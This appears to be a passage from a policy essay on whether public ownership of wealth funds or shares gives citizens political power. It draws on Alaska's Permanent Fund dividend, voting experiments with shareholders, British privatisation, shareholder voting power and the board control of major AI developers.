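The 2024 formula amount is Wielechowski's own figure, reported in the Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*, and the 2025 amount comes from the governor's budget. The 2024 and 2026 payments include one-off energy relief of $298 and $200. According to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), the 2025 dividend was the smallest in the state's history after inflation. For a family of four, the 2026 payment was about $10,800 below the formula amount.

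Voters punished the cuts to some extent. Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in October 2018, when he was far behind in the polls, though he had other political problems too. Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends and repayment of what earlier cuts had withheld. As governor, he repeatedly proposed large dividends that legislators would not fund. In 2019 he tried to fund them through deep cuts to the state university and other services, which provoked a campaign to recall him.

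Elections still seem to affect the amount. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that legislators have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. The pattern is clear from 2022 onwards, with each election-year payment larger than the previous year's and, so far, the following year's. Some of this is luck, since the record $3,284 payment in 2022 followed a jump in oil prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and surplus oil revenue also raised the 2024 payment. Persily (2026), in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer*, complains that candidates promise bigger dividends every election summer. Even empty promises are some evidence that voters care about the dividend.

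Legislators resist because the sums are large. For the budget year that began in July 2026, Dunleavy proposed $2.37 billion for dividends, up from $685 million. According to the Legislative Finance Division's *Overview of the Governor's FY27 Budget* (2026), this would leave a $1.54 billion deficit and use up almost half of the state's main budget reserve in a single year. The proposed dividend would have cost almost as much as the state's general spending on education and health combined.

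### Taxes or smaller dividends

Most Alaskans would probably lose less from a tax than from dividend cuts. A cut takes the same amount from everyone, so the $2,700 cut in 2026 is 13.5% of a $20,000 income but 1.35% of a $200,000 income. An income tax that raised the same amount would take more from high earners and would also apply to the many workers who fly in from other states. *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley 2026) quotes the economist Matthew Berman, who called the cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed". Keithley, who campaigns for full dividends, says the cuts cost 80% of Alaskan families more than the alternatives would.

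Surveys suggest that many residents agree, at least when the alternative is losing the dividend completely. The Economic Security Project, an American group that campaigns for cash payments, commissioned a survey of about 1,000 Alaskan voters in 2017, and 64% said they would rather pay a state income tax than see the dividend end. In 1984, when the dividend was two years old, roughly seven in ten had said they would rather lose it than pay the tax. People had apparently become much more attached to the payment. But the 2017 result probably overstates how many people would accept a tax to restore the dividend, because legislators have only shrunk it, not ended it.

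If Keithley's 80% is roughly right, a large majority with a shared interest has lost this argument every year for a decade. One reason may be that high earners would each lose far more from an income tax than a typical family loses from a smaller dividend, so they have more reason to organise. The procedure also works against recipients. Since the court's ruling, supporters of a full dividend have had to assemble a majority every year, while a new tax needs its own majority and a governor willing to sign it. If neither happens, the dividend stays small. Residents who receive the dividend also send children to school and need roads cleared of snow, so many aren't sure they want the full amount.

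### Voting and work

A larger dividend seems to increase voter turnout. In *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout*, James, Rivera and Smith (2025) use the fact that Alaskans receive their money about a month before election day, in amounts that change from year to year. They estimate that a 10% increase in the payment, about $190, raises turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. The effect is concentrated among young and poor people. Their survey evidence suggests that the money makes people less apathetic about politics.

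The estimate is most reliable for the years before 2016, when a formula set the amount. Since then politicians have chosen it, and they might pay more when they expect a close election, but a close election would raise turnout anyway. If the result holds, it is a problem for Hammond's theory, because a smaller cheque would make young and poor residents less likely to vote against the politicians who cut it, even though they have the most to lose in proportion to their income.

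Loeffler (2022), in *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?*, also argues that such a payment can raise turnout, but uses a different method, comparing how turnout changed in Alaska and elsewhere after the dividend began. Only one state introduced a dividend, and oil was changing Alaska quickly in the early 1980s, so it is hard to be sure that the dividend caused the difference.

The dividend application has also made it easier to vote. In 2016 Alaskans approved a measure that registers adults to vote when they apply for their dividend, unless they opt out (Ballotpedia, *Alaska Voter Registration via the Permanent Fund Dividend Application, Ballot Measure 1*). We can't tell from this measure or the turnout studies whether recipients vote to defend the fund.

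The payments don't seem to have stopped people from working. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before 1982. They found no effect on overall employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. They suggest that some people may have worked less while spending from the dividend created jobs for others. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (2024) estimates that the dividend has also reduced the number of Alaskans below the poverty line by 20% to 40% since 1990.

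### Did voters or the constitution save the fund?

On one reading of this history, Hammond was half right. His constituency made the fund too popular to raid but couldn't protect the dividend once the state ran short of money. On the other reading, the constitution protected the principal, and the constituency only slowed the cuts to the dividend.

The second reading fits the legal limits on spending very well. Legislators couldn't spend the principal, which is still there, but they could spend the earnings, and from 2018 they used most of them for the budget. The principal had also been off limits for six years before anybody received a dividend, so recipients can't have protected it at first.

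But Alaskans can amend their constitution, and a government facing a shortfall of several billion dollars had an obvious reason to ask them to. No proposal to release the principal has come close to passing. After the 1999 result, few politicians would have wanted to put one on the ballot. Their reluctance reflects a kind of voter influence that is hard to document.

The earnings reserve is a better test, because an ordinary majority could have emptied it at any time. Alaska also had two other large savings accounts, which paid no dividend and together held roughly $15 billion in 2014. An ordinary majority could also spend the Statutory Budget Reserve, which is now empty. Spending from the Constitutional Budget Reserve usually takes a three-quarters vote, and that account is down to about $3 billion. Legislators spent most of this money before they took any of the fund's earnings for the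 budget. Hammond would have predicted this, although the comparison isn't perfect, since the state had set up both accounts partly to cover deficits.

It is harder to credit recipients with what has happened since 2018. The 5% limit and the dividend formula are both ordinary laws, but legislators appear to have kept to the limit while ignoring the formula. They have their own reason to be careful, because the fund now supplies more than 55% of the state's unrestricted revenue. At times they have protected it from the dividend's supporters. In 2021 Dunleavy proposed going well over the limit, partly to pay larger dividends, and legislators refused. In each of two budget years, they also moved $4 billion from the earnings reserve into the principal, where neither they nor the governor could spend it. A yearly cheque gives people a reason to stop others from raiding a fund, but they may also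 want to take too much from it themselves.

The constitution therefore seems to be the main reason the principal survived. The constituency kept the earnings out of the budget for more than thirty years, but it has had much less success since the state came to depend on that money.

Both sides now want to write more into the constitution. In February 2026 Dunleavy's budget director, Lacey Sanders (2026), presented a plan for a constitutional "50/50" dividend that would give residents half of the yearly draw, or around $3,000 each at this year's values. The fund's trustees would instead merge the two parts of the fund and extend constitutional protection to 95% of it, while legislators would still decide how to spend the yearly draw, as the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation explains. They worry that the earnings reserve could run out while the principal stayed locked. The Legislative Finance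 Division estimated a 33% chance that the reserve would fall short of a full draw at some point in the next ten years. The trustees' plan would make the fund safer but give the dividend no more protection than it has now.

### Who controls the investments?

The fund held $32.5 billion of stock in June 2026, but dividend recipients have no vote on how it uses those shares. Six trustees oversee the investments, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board of Trustees Ethics Audit Cybersecurity Committee Meeting Packet* (2026). Two of them head state departments. The governor appoints the other four to staggered four-year terms and can remove them only for cause. The fund votes its shares on economic grounds, according to *FY27 Budget Insights* from Must Read Alaska, a conservative news site. A resident who wanted it to vote differently would have to persuade the trustees,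 or help elect another governor and wait for seats to open.

Alaska already resembles an automated economy in that its government gets most of its revenue from oil and investments and barely taxes what residents earn. But Alaskans had jobs, savings and ordinary political power. They could strike, fund campaigns and move to another state, and they still couldn't keep the formula dividend. People without work would presumably find it harder to protect a dividend like this.

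They would also care more about the cuts. In most years the cuts have cost a working Alaskan the equivalent of a week or two's pay, which is annoying but rarely a reason to organise. If people lived mostly on the dividend, cutting it by three-quarters would provoke a far bigger reaction than anything Alaska has seen. That reaction might still fail, because people who had just lost most of their income would have little money to keep up a long campaign.

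## Does owning capital change how people vote?

Alaskans had a reason to defend a yearly payment, but they owned no shares they could sell, vote or watch rise in price. Supporters of universal basic capital expect shareholders to form a stronger constituency. Comparing shareholders with other people can't show whether ownership changes how people vote, because the two groups differ in many other ways. *Does the accumulation of assets shape voting preferences*, a study of British voters, gives the example of parents who pass on both money and political views to their children. The best evidence comes from people who received assets at random or for another reason unrelated to their politics.

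### Israeli voters in 2015

About six weeks before Israel's March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo divided 1,345 Jewish voters at random (*Valuing Peace*, 2018). They offered 1,036 of them shares, or money to invest in shares, worth about $50 or $100. The other 309 got nothing. The assets followed the prices of Israeli or Palestinian companies and stock indexes. Each week participants could trade up to a tenth of their holdings, and they lost that tenth if they entered no decision, which gave them a reason to follow the market.

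Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate, anonymous surveys so that people wouldn't guess the study's purpose. This seems to have worked. When asked at the end what researchers could learn from the study, only one of the 840 people who had accepted assets mentioned the elections.

In Israel, left and right differ mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians, and much less over economic policy. Parties of the left, which wanted to restart peace talks, won 24.8% of the control group and 30.9% of the people offered assets. Parties of the right won 35.8% and 31.2%. After adjustment for past votes and other differences, a rise on the left this large would appear by chance about once in 90 trials if the assets had no effect. The evidence for the fall on the right is weaker, at about once in 15. The sample contained extra swing voters. Weighted to match the electorate, the results show a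 gain of about four points for the left and a loss of about five for the right.

Self-interest doesn't seem to explain the change in votes, even though peace talks tend to raise share prices. Jha and Shayo had cashed out about a third of the participants the weekend before the election, and those people changed their votes at least as much as the ones who still held shares. An offer of $50 also had about the same effect as one of $100. The surveys suggest that following the market made people think more about what the conflict cost the whole economy. The effect on voting intentions was still present a year later.

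The experiment changed which parties participants chose but had no noticeable effect on whether they voted. It also required them to pay attention every week, so an American child whose index fund stays locked until adulthood, or a parent who never opens the app, might learn much less from owning shares.

### Shares and economic views

A similar experiment in England, reported in *How financial markets shape social values and political views* (Margalit and Shayo, 2021), looked at opinions about the economy. Of the 2,700 adults in the full sample, 60% had never invested in the stock market. In the experiment, 1,560 people received £50 each to invest over six weeks. Some got other kinds of asset for comparison, and a control group got none.

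People who invested in stocks moved to the right on merit and personal responsibility, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How equity ownership shapes values* (2020). They became more inclined to think that people deserve what they earn. In an earlier version of the study, Margalit and Shayo (2017) also found more support for privatising national insurance, the British system that pays for state pensions and some other benefits. This could be a problem for anyone who hopes to combine capital accounts with a generous welfare state, because citizens who get used to investing may become less willing to pay for neighbours who invested badly.

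In Finland, larger sums moved votes in the same direction. Finns who wanted a landline telephone used to buy a certificate that made them part-owners of the local phone company. In 1998 and 1999, three of the 17 companies turned these certificates into shares listed on the stock exchange. *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2013) estimates that about 120,000 people became owners of listed shares for the first time. On the first day of trading, one certificate was worth €3,088 in the Helsinki company, €2,145 in Tampere and €262 in central Finland. Three years later, at least three-quarters of the recipients still held their shares.

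Kaustia and colleagues compared election results by postcode in 1995 and 2003. In their most cautious estimate, the main right-of-centre party gained about one percentage point, on top of its usual 12.5% or so, where the phone company had listed its shares. The published version of *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* puts the gain at 1.7 to 2.7 points. As in Israel, turnout did not clearly change.

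The Finnish owners had little to gain from the change in their politics. They had owned the same companies before, and by one calculation a one-percentage-point cut in the company tax rate would have saved each of them about 60 cents a year. Kaustia and colleagues think that a listed share reminds people that they are investors more than a phone certificate does. If so, a stake in a state fund might affect people's views less than the same money in a personal account that shows its market price.

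The Finnish result is less secure than the Israeli one. Only three companies converted, and one of them served Helsinki during a technology boom. Kaustia and colleagues found similar effects when they compared these areas with others whose earlier votes had followed the same path, but something else could have changed in the three regions at the same time. The results are also by postcode, so they can't show that the new shareholders were the people who switched parties.

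Similarly, *The Financialization of Policy Preferences* (Pagliari, Phillips and Young, 2018) found in three sets of American survey data that people who own financial assets are less likely to support strict financial regulation. This is only a correlation, and people who dislike regulation may be more willing to invest.

### Owners who turned against a government

The English Civil War is an older and more hopeful example. In the early seventeenth century, English companies trading overseas began to sell shares to people who were not merchants. The king had wide powers over foreign trade and could ruin such a company by favouring its rivals. *Financial Asset Holdings and Political Attitudes* (Jha, 2015) used 1,842 biographies of members of Parliament to test whether investors became more likely to oppose the king.

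Jha compared the men who were legally able to sign a binding share contract when the companies offered new shares with those who were not, usually because they were too young. Which group a man fell into was largely an accident of birth, so a later difference in their politics probably came from the shares. Those who could invest were more likely to support Parliament's control of government. Jha wrote in an earlier version of the paper, quoted by the political scientist Chris Blattman, that this happened "chiefly among those lacking prior overseas interests".

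So ownership can give people a reason to restrain a ruler, which is what supporters of broad ownership want. But these shareholders already had the power to act on that reason because they sat in Parliament, which controlled taxes and later raised an army. A citizen who owned shares but had no seat in Parliament would have the same reason to restrain the ruler but far less power to do it.

Ordinary American voters reacted similarly after the First World War. The government had sold Liberty bonds to millions of households to pay for the war, and the bonds then lost value while a Democrat was president. In *Financial Asset Ownership and Political Partisanship*, Hilt and Rahn estimate the effect of owning bonds by using the influenza epidemic of autumn 1918, which disrupted the largest sales campaign more in some counties than in others. Counties where more people owned bonds turned against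 the Democrats in the presidential elections of 1920 and 1924. The epidemic might have affected votes in other ways, but the finding fits Hammond's idea that people will punish politicians who cost them money.

The bondholders were angry that their bonds had fallen in price, though nobody had taken the bonds away. Such anger gives politicians a reason to keep prices high, which could be quite different from protecting citizens' rights as owners.

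In *Saumitra Jha*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business interview about the Civil War study, Jha suggests that policymakers could use financial assets to reduce "resistance to beneficial reforms". A company could use them too, and it would decide for itself which reforms were beneficial. SpaceX's gifts to children might make some families less willing to support rules that SpaceX dislikes, whatever the donors intended.

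### Council homes and state companies in Britain

Margaret Thatcher's governments made the best-known modern attempt to create a nation of owners. From 1980, council tenants had the right to buy the homes they rented from local authorities, at discounts that started at about a third of the market price. More than a million households had done so by the end of the decade. The government also sold shares in British Telecom, British Gas and other state companies to the public, usually at a price that gave buyers a quick profit.

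The number of British shareholders rose from about 3 million in 1979 to around 11 million in the early 1990s. But most of the newcomers owned small amounts in one or two companies, and many soon sold. The portion of the British stock market held by individuals fell from about 28% in 1981 to about 20% a decade later, as pension funds, insurers and foreign investors bought more.

Tenants who bought their homes were more likely to vote Conservative than those who kept renting. Heath, Jowell and colleagues argued in *Understanding Political Change* (1991) that most of this difference predated the sales. Buyers already tended to be better off and more Conservative, and buying a home or a few shares seems to have converted few people to the Conservatives.

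The sales may have had more influence on the opposition. The Labour Party promised in 1983 to end the right to buy, but had accepted it by the 1987 election. Its 1987 manifesto still proposed to convert private shares in British Telecom and British Gas into a new kind of security. When Labour won in 1997, it left the companies privately owned. Labour had lost four elections by then and had many reasons to change its policies, so the new owners can't explain the whole change. Still, a party that needs the votes of several million owners will be careful about threatening their property, even if those owners never switch parties.

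The new government did take some of the money through a one-off tax of about £5.2 billion on the privatised utilities in 1997, arguing that the state had sold them too cheaply. The tax was popular. Shareholders kept their shares but didn't have enough political influence to protect the profits.

### Do people guard public money that they feel is theirs?

A citizens' wealth fund gives people no shares of their own, but it could still produce a constituency if they thought of the money as theirs. *Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) tested this in Uganda, first with a game.

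One player, the leader, received a common fund of 10 units and decided how much to pass to another player, the citizen. The citizen chose in advance the lowest amount they would accept. If the leader passed on less, the citizen paid one unit and the leader lost four. Citizens never played the same leader twice, so satisfaction was the only benefit they got from punishing one.

In one version, the organisers said that the fund came from oil and that five of the 10 units were "the share of the oil money that belongs to you". Citizens who heard this demanded about 0.4 units more than those who did not, on top of an average of roughly five. Foreign aid had almost the same effect, and so did taxing the citizen's own earnings to fill the fund. Telling citizens that oil money was meant to belong to all Ugandans made no difference. If this holds outside a game, telling each person how much of a fund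 is theirs should make the public more demanding than telling them it belongs to the nation.

But it may not hold. De la Cuesta and colleagues also ran an experiment within a national survey of 2,514 Ugandans. Interviewers told some people how much their household would have received if the government had divided ten years of oil or aid money equally, then asked them to plan how they would have spent it. Everyone could then take small political actions, such as sending a message to an official or directing a donation to an anti-corruption group.

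The exercise made heads of household feel more strongly that the money was theirs, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers normally vary). Their political action changed by an average of only 0.04 standard deviations for aid and 0.02 for oil, and neither differs reliably from zero. The margin of error allows for a modest effect of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

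People who began with little confidence in their political influence became somewhat more active, while more confident people became slightly less so. De la Cuesta and colleagues had predicted the opposite pattern, and the evidence for the first group is weak, so the finding needs another test. They suggest that some people may have been discouraged to learn how much money they had missed out on. A fund that publishes how little each citizen receives could have the same effect.

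An experiment in Indonesia had a similar result. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) studied 1,863 people in Blora, a district of Java that relied on transfers from the central government and expected oil money. Half earned 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40) for taking part and paid back 4,000 as a pretend local tax. The rest earned 10,000, paid no tax and heard that most of the district's money came from transfers and natural resources. Both groups kept 10,000 rupiah.

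Of those who had paid the tax, 81% wanted to learn more about the district budget, compared with 76% of the others. But when Paler gave everyone a postcard for judging the government, 78% of the taxed group and 79% of the untaxed group returned it to a box about ten minutes' walk away. The taxed group's postcards were more critical only among people who had not heard how the district really spent its money. *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a 2022 recheck of Paler's data that reproduced seven of the eight claims it examined.

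Other studies conflict on whether taxes matter at all. In Ugandan games run by Lucy Martin, who also worked on "Owning It", taxing people's earnings made them 12% more willing to punish leaders. The figure was 30% among those with the most experience of paying taxes. But *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), which used representative samples in Ghana and Uganda, found that citizens cared roughly as much about how leaders spent oil and aid money as about how they spent taxes.

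That is mildly encouraging for a country that relies on AI profits, since its citizens might still feel entitled to a say. It doesn't fully answer the argument about rentier states, because none of these experiments changed how much a government needed its taxpayers.

### When shareholders want something else

Owning a home can make people more active in local politics. In *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001), the economist William Fischel argued that American homeowners pay close attention to local politics because most of their wealth is in one house. In *Does Homeownership Influence Political Behavior?* (2022), Hall and Yoder linked property records to voting records in Ohio and North Carolina and found that people voted more often in local elections after buying a home. The increase was almost twice as large when land-use rules were on the ballot. Many owners use this influence to block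 new homes nearby, which protects the value of their own homes and makes housing more expensive for everyone else.

Citizens who owned AI shares could behave in the same way. A safety rule that delayed a new model would reduce their wealth, at least for a while. So would a tax on AI profits, or a new competitor that forced prices down. A scheme meant to give the public power over AI companies might instead lead millions of people to side with those companies.

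The calculation gives the opposite result for most people with jobs today. Suppose a government is considering dropping safety tests that slow the automation of office work, and that doing so would raise AI share prices by 20%. The table shows how much an office worker earning $50,000 a year would gain as a shareholder.

| AI shares owned | Gain from a 20% rise | Extra yearly income, drawing 4% | Lost pay the gain would cover |
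| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30,000 | $6,000 | $240 | About six weeks |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $2,400 | About 14 months |
| $1 million | $200,000 | $8,000 | Four years |

For the worker in the first row, the expected loss would cancel the whole gain if dropping the tests raised the chance of losing a year's pay by 12 percentage points. If the worker expected to be out of work for five years, an extra risk of 2.4 points would be enough. The shares would have to rise more than fortyfold for 4% of their value each year to replace the salary permanently. A worker with $30,000 in AI shares should therefore usually vote to protect their job rather than the value of their shares.

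It isn't clear that people make this calculation. In Israel and Finland, some people changed their votes even when the money at stake was trivial or already gone. A shareholder can see today's share price on a phone, while a slightly higher chance of losing a job in three years is easy to ignore. But the Israeli participants moved towards the parties they thought were better for the whole economy. A shareholder who feared that an AI accident would crash the market might also want stricter rules.

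### Would owning the whole market help?

One reply is to give people a small share of every company. *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (Hawley and Williams, 2000) makes the general argument about pension funds so large that they own part of almost everything. An owner like that can't gain from a company that makes money by harming the others, because the owner's other shares lose value.

Suppose a household has $30,000 in an index fund, and an AI company makes up 5% of the market. The company wants to release a product that would raise its own value by 20% but expose other businesses to fraud and cut their value by 2%. The household would gain $300 on its $1,500 stake in the AI company and lose $570 on the other $28,500, so it should want a regulator to stop the release. If it had put all $30,000 into the AI company, it would gain $6,000 and want the release to go ahead.

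The reply is weaker for rules that cover the whole AI industry. In 2025, a few technology companies with large AI businesses made up about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If dropping a rule raised the value of that third by 20% and cut the rest by 2%, the same household would gain $2,000 and lose $400. It would lose money overall only if the other companies fell by more than 10%. A global index would contain a smaller share of AI companies, but still a large one.

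Some harms don't appear in share prices. If AI let every company replace its staff cheaply, profits might rise across the market, and index funds would then gain value despite mass unemployment. Share prices also don't reflect harm to people who own nothing, or to countries with few listed companies. A disaster large enough to ruin the whole economy would hurt index investors badly, but they, like anyone, might still underestimate a small chance of it.

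Broad ownership may also make people want competition less. A person who owns every airline gains nothing when one of them cuts fares to win passengers from another. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu estimated in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) that shared ownership of airlines had raised American fares by 3% to 7% on the average route. Other economists dispute the estimate. If it is roughly right, people who owned every AI developer through an index fund might be content with high prices for AI, even though they would pay those prices as customers.

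A diversified fund therefore makes citizens better judges of a single reckless company than an AI-only fund like the one Sanders proposes. But AI shares are probably better insurance against losing work to AI, and owning them also gives households a stronger reason to resist limits on automation. A fund could hold a mix of AI and other shares, or hold only AI shares under voting rules that put safety ahead of returns, as in Sanders's bill.

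### If people lived on their shares

All of this evidence comes from people who could earn a living in other ways. The Israeli and English participants held stakes worth less than a week's pay. Even the Helsinki certificate was worth less than a fifth of a typical year's income in the Finnish areas affected. Nobody has tested what happens to people's politics when shares provide nearly all the money they spend.

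Material interest would probably matter much more if people lived on income from AI shares. Suppose a safety rule cuts that income by 10%. A worker who draws $1,200 a year from $30,000 of shares would lose $120, and might not notice. A person without a job who draws $40,000 a year from $1 million of shares would lose $4,000. With no wage to protect, that person would also lack the reason most workers today have to side against AI companies. The remaining reason would be the danger that the AI itself might pose, which is harder to weigh against a loss of monthly income.

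Retired people are the nearest real example of a large group who live without wages, and politicians seldom ignore them. Andrea Campbell showed in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the American public pension, helped turn older people from one of the least politically active age groups into the most active. When governments threatened to cut it, they wrote to Congress in large numbers. This suggests that people can defend an income they depend on even if they cannot strike. But American workers pay for Social Security through their taxes and expect to receive it one day, so retired people have allies among them. Shareholders in a fully automated economy would have no workers to support them.

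## How much control do small shareholders have over a company?

Citizens who want to influence an AI company through politics have to persuade a government to act. If they owned voting shares, they could try to influence the company directly, but their success would depend mostly on who else has votes.

### What shareholders can decide

Shareholders in an American company elect its board of directors, usually every year. They also vote on mergers and on changes to the charter, the document that sets out the rights of each kind of share. The directors appoint the chief executive and have authority over nearly everything else, including dividends. So shareholders who wanted an AI company to hold back a new model couldn't order a delay. They would have to elect directors who favoured one, and the company might release the model long before the next election.

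Most of these elections have only as many candidates as seats, because the board nominates the candidates and anyone who wants to run others has to pay for the campaign. Shareholders can still refuse to support a nominee, but few do. According to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), ISS, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote, opposed 36.2% of nominees at recently listed companies. Nominees at these companies still averaged nearly 93% support.

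Shareholders can also put their own proposals to a vote, but most of these are advisory. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* counts 334 such votes in the year to June 2026, down from 627 two years earlier. Only 13 proposals passed, all of them about corporate governance. In 2026 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, stopped giving companies substantive guidance on which proposals they could leave off the ballot. Companies don't seem to have excluded many more as a result, according to the Forum's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), but both companies and shareholders had to worry more about lawsuits.

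### Why most small shareholders don't vote

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described how, as companies grew, their shares spread among so many people that no owner had enough to direct the managers. The managers then controlled property that belonged to others. Berle and Means judged that managers already controlled about 44% of the 200 largest American companies.

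Small shareholders have good reason to leave decisions to the managers. Suppose 10 million people each own $30,000 of a $300 billion company, and they are voting on a change that would raise its value by 1%. Each would gain $300 if it passed. Studying the question takes two hours, which are worth $60 to someone who values their time at $30 an hour. Studying it is therefore worthwhile only if their own vote has at least a one in five chance of changing the result.

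The real chance is far smaller. If everyone else voted by coin toss, one more vote would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of breaking a tie, so the expected gain from two hours of study would be less than 8 cents. If the others leaned even slightly to one side, the chance would be practically zero.

A campaign to persuade other shareholders has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose it would cost $1 million and have a one in ten chance of winning the vote. An investor with 5% of the company could expect to gain $15 million and might well pay for the campaign, while an investor with $30,000 in shares could expect to gain $30.

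Voting figures fit this reasoning. In the 2025 season, individual investors voted 28% of their shares, the lowest rate in nine years, while institutions such as pension funds voted 76.6% of theirs (Society for Corporate Governance, 2025). These numbers come from Broadridge, which handles much of American shareholder voting. ECGI's *The investor as citizen in a changing capitalist order* reports that only 11% of individual investors vote. That figure seems to count people instead of shares, and it is probably lower because people with larger holdings vote more often.

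When small shareholders don't vote, the votes of large ones count for more. Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026), in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, calculate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together hold about 22% of a typical S&P 500 company but cast about 29% of the votes. As an example of these firms' influence, they cite State Street's campaign for companies to appoint more women as directors. BlackRock and Vanguard soon joined, and 495 American companies added at least one woman to their boards.

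### Letting fund investors choose

Fund managers have started to offer some of their votes back to investors. In Vanguard's programme, an investor picks one of several voting policies, and Vanguard applies it to that investor's portion of the fund. Picking a policy takes much less effort than studying thousands of ballot items.

Few people have used Vanguard's programme. Vanguard (2025) reports that about 82,000 investors had chosen a policy by July 2025. They held nearly $9 billion of the $264 billion in the eligible funds, or about 3.4%, more than three times the 2024 participation rate. Among clients who hold the funds directly in Vanguard brokerage accounts, the rate was on track to pass 10%. By spring 2026 the programme covered roughly 22 million investors and $3.6 trillion. In Vanguard's own research, 57% of investors said they wanted to take part in such programmes, which means many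 people like the idea but never get round to choosing a policy.

About 65% of the investors who did choose picked a policy other than Vanguard's own. They are an unusual group, since most investors made no choice, but their choices are a reason not to assume that the rest agree with Vanguard.

Hart and colleagues think such programmes can't solve the problem even if they grow. If most investors ignore the menu, the fund manager keeps their votes. If most use it, power moves to the advisory firms that write the policies, and a few firms again decide how millions of shares vote. That would be better for investors than having no choice, because they could switch policies, but they could only choose among positions that others had written.

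### How much power does a block have?

A large block of shares can carry more voting power than its percentage suggests. One standard measure of voting power is the Shapley value. If voters join the "yes" side one at a time in random order, a voter's Shapley value is the chance that their shares are the ones that bring the total up to a majority.

Milnor and Shapley's *Values of Large Games II* (1978) analyzes voting when a few big holders face an "ocean" of tiny ones. Suppose a single big holder has a fraction w of the votes and the ocean has the remaining 1 − w. The big holder is equally likely to join at any point as the ocean's votes come in, and decides the outcome if the ocean's votes so far fall short of half the total by no more than w. The chance of this is w/(1 − w) for any w up to one half.

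This is the block's votes divided by everyone else's, so low turnout among small holders makes the block stronger. The last column of the table assumes only half of the other shares vote.

| Block's share of all votes | Power if everyone votes | Power if half of the other shares vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% |
| One third | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

A holder with exactly half of the votes gets 100% because nothing can pass without them, and they need only one other shareholder to win. The formula doesn't account for shareholders' preferences. In practice most shareholders side with the board, so a fund that opposed the board would win less often than the table suggests.

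It also assumes no other large holder. If a founder has 40% of the votes, the power of a 5% block falls from 5.3% to about 2.5%. If the founder has more than half, no other block, even one of 49%, has any power in ordinary votes, because the founder can win them alone.

If the 5% were split among 10 million people, each person's power would be about one two-hundred-millionth. Their Shapley values would still add up to about 5%, but that total means little if they don't vote the same way. If they all voted and their opinions were evenly balanced, the difference between their yes and no votes would typically be about 0.002% of the company's votes. Even if 60% of them agreed, at a turnout of 28% they would add only 0.28% to the winning side's lead, compared with 5% for a single fund with the same shares.

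### Who elects the boards of AI developers?

At most of the leading American AI developers, one person or a small group already controls the election of directors.

| Developer | Who chooses most of the board | When outside shareholders could decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly more than half of the votes | If the two founders disagreed or gave up some of their votes |
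| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | If Zuckerberg gave up enough high-vote shares |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk, with about 82% of the votes | If Musk gave up most of his high-vote shares |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, for four of seven seats | For the other three seats, if the founders couldn't agree or too few of them remained |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | No terms for public shareholders published |

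Page and Brin control Alphabet with about 6% of its shares because theirs carry ten votes each. At both Alphabet and Meta, most outside investors have supported proposals to give every share one vote, and the founders have voted them down every time. A new public holder with 5% of the ordinary shares could add its votes to those of the outside investors but couldn't pass a proposal the founders opposed.

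Musk has even more control at SpaceX. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), holders of the ten-vote Class B shares alone elect a majority of the board, and Musk owns most of those shares. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman. The Miami Herald notes that boards at other companies with founders' shares can usually try to dismiss the chief executive.

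Small shareholders at SpaceX have also lost some of the usual alternatives to voting. To sue directors on the company's behalf, shareholders must together hold 3% of the shares, which would have cost about $53 billion at the expected listing price of $135. In a letter to Musk, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors, a group of large pension funds and other investors, objected to a similar 3% threshold for submitting a proposal. The proposer must also seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes, which requires asking Musk because all other shareholders together have only about 18%.

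The shares Musk has promised to America's children would together carry only about 0.1% of the votes. SpaceX also sends disputes to a Texas business court or arbitration and bars shareholders from suing as a group. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that lawyers expect somebody to challenge these rules in court. Until a challenge succeeds, an owner of one share has little reason to sue alone.

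### Anthropic and OpenAI

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it gave its seven founders a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together carry the other 49.9%, however many the company issues. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that Class A holders generally can't affect any result "regardless of how they vote".

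There are two exceptions. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share of the votes, those votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' share also disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. In either case, a 5% block of Class A shares would have some power, but only in votes on mergers and similar matters and on three of the seven directors.

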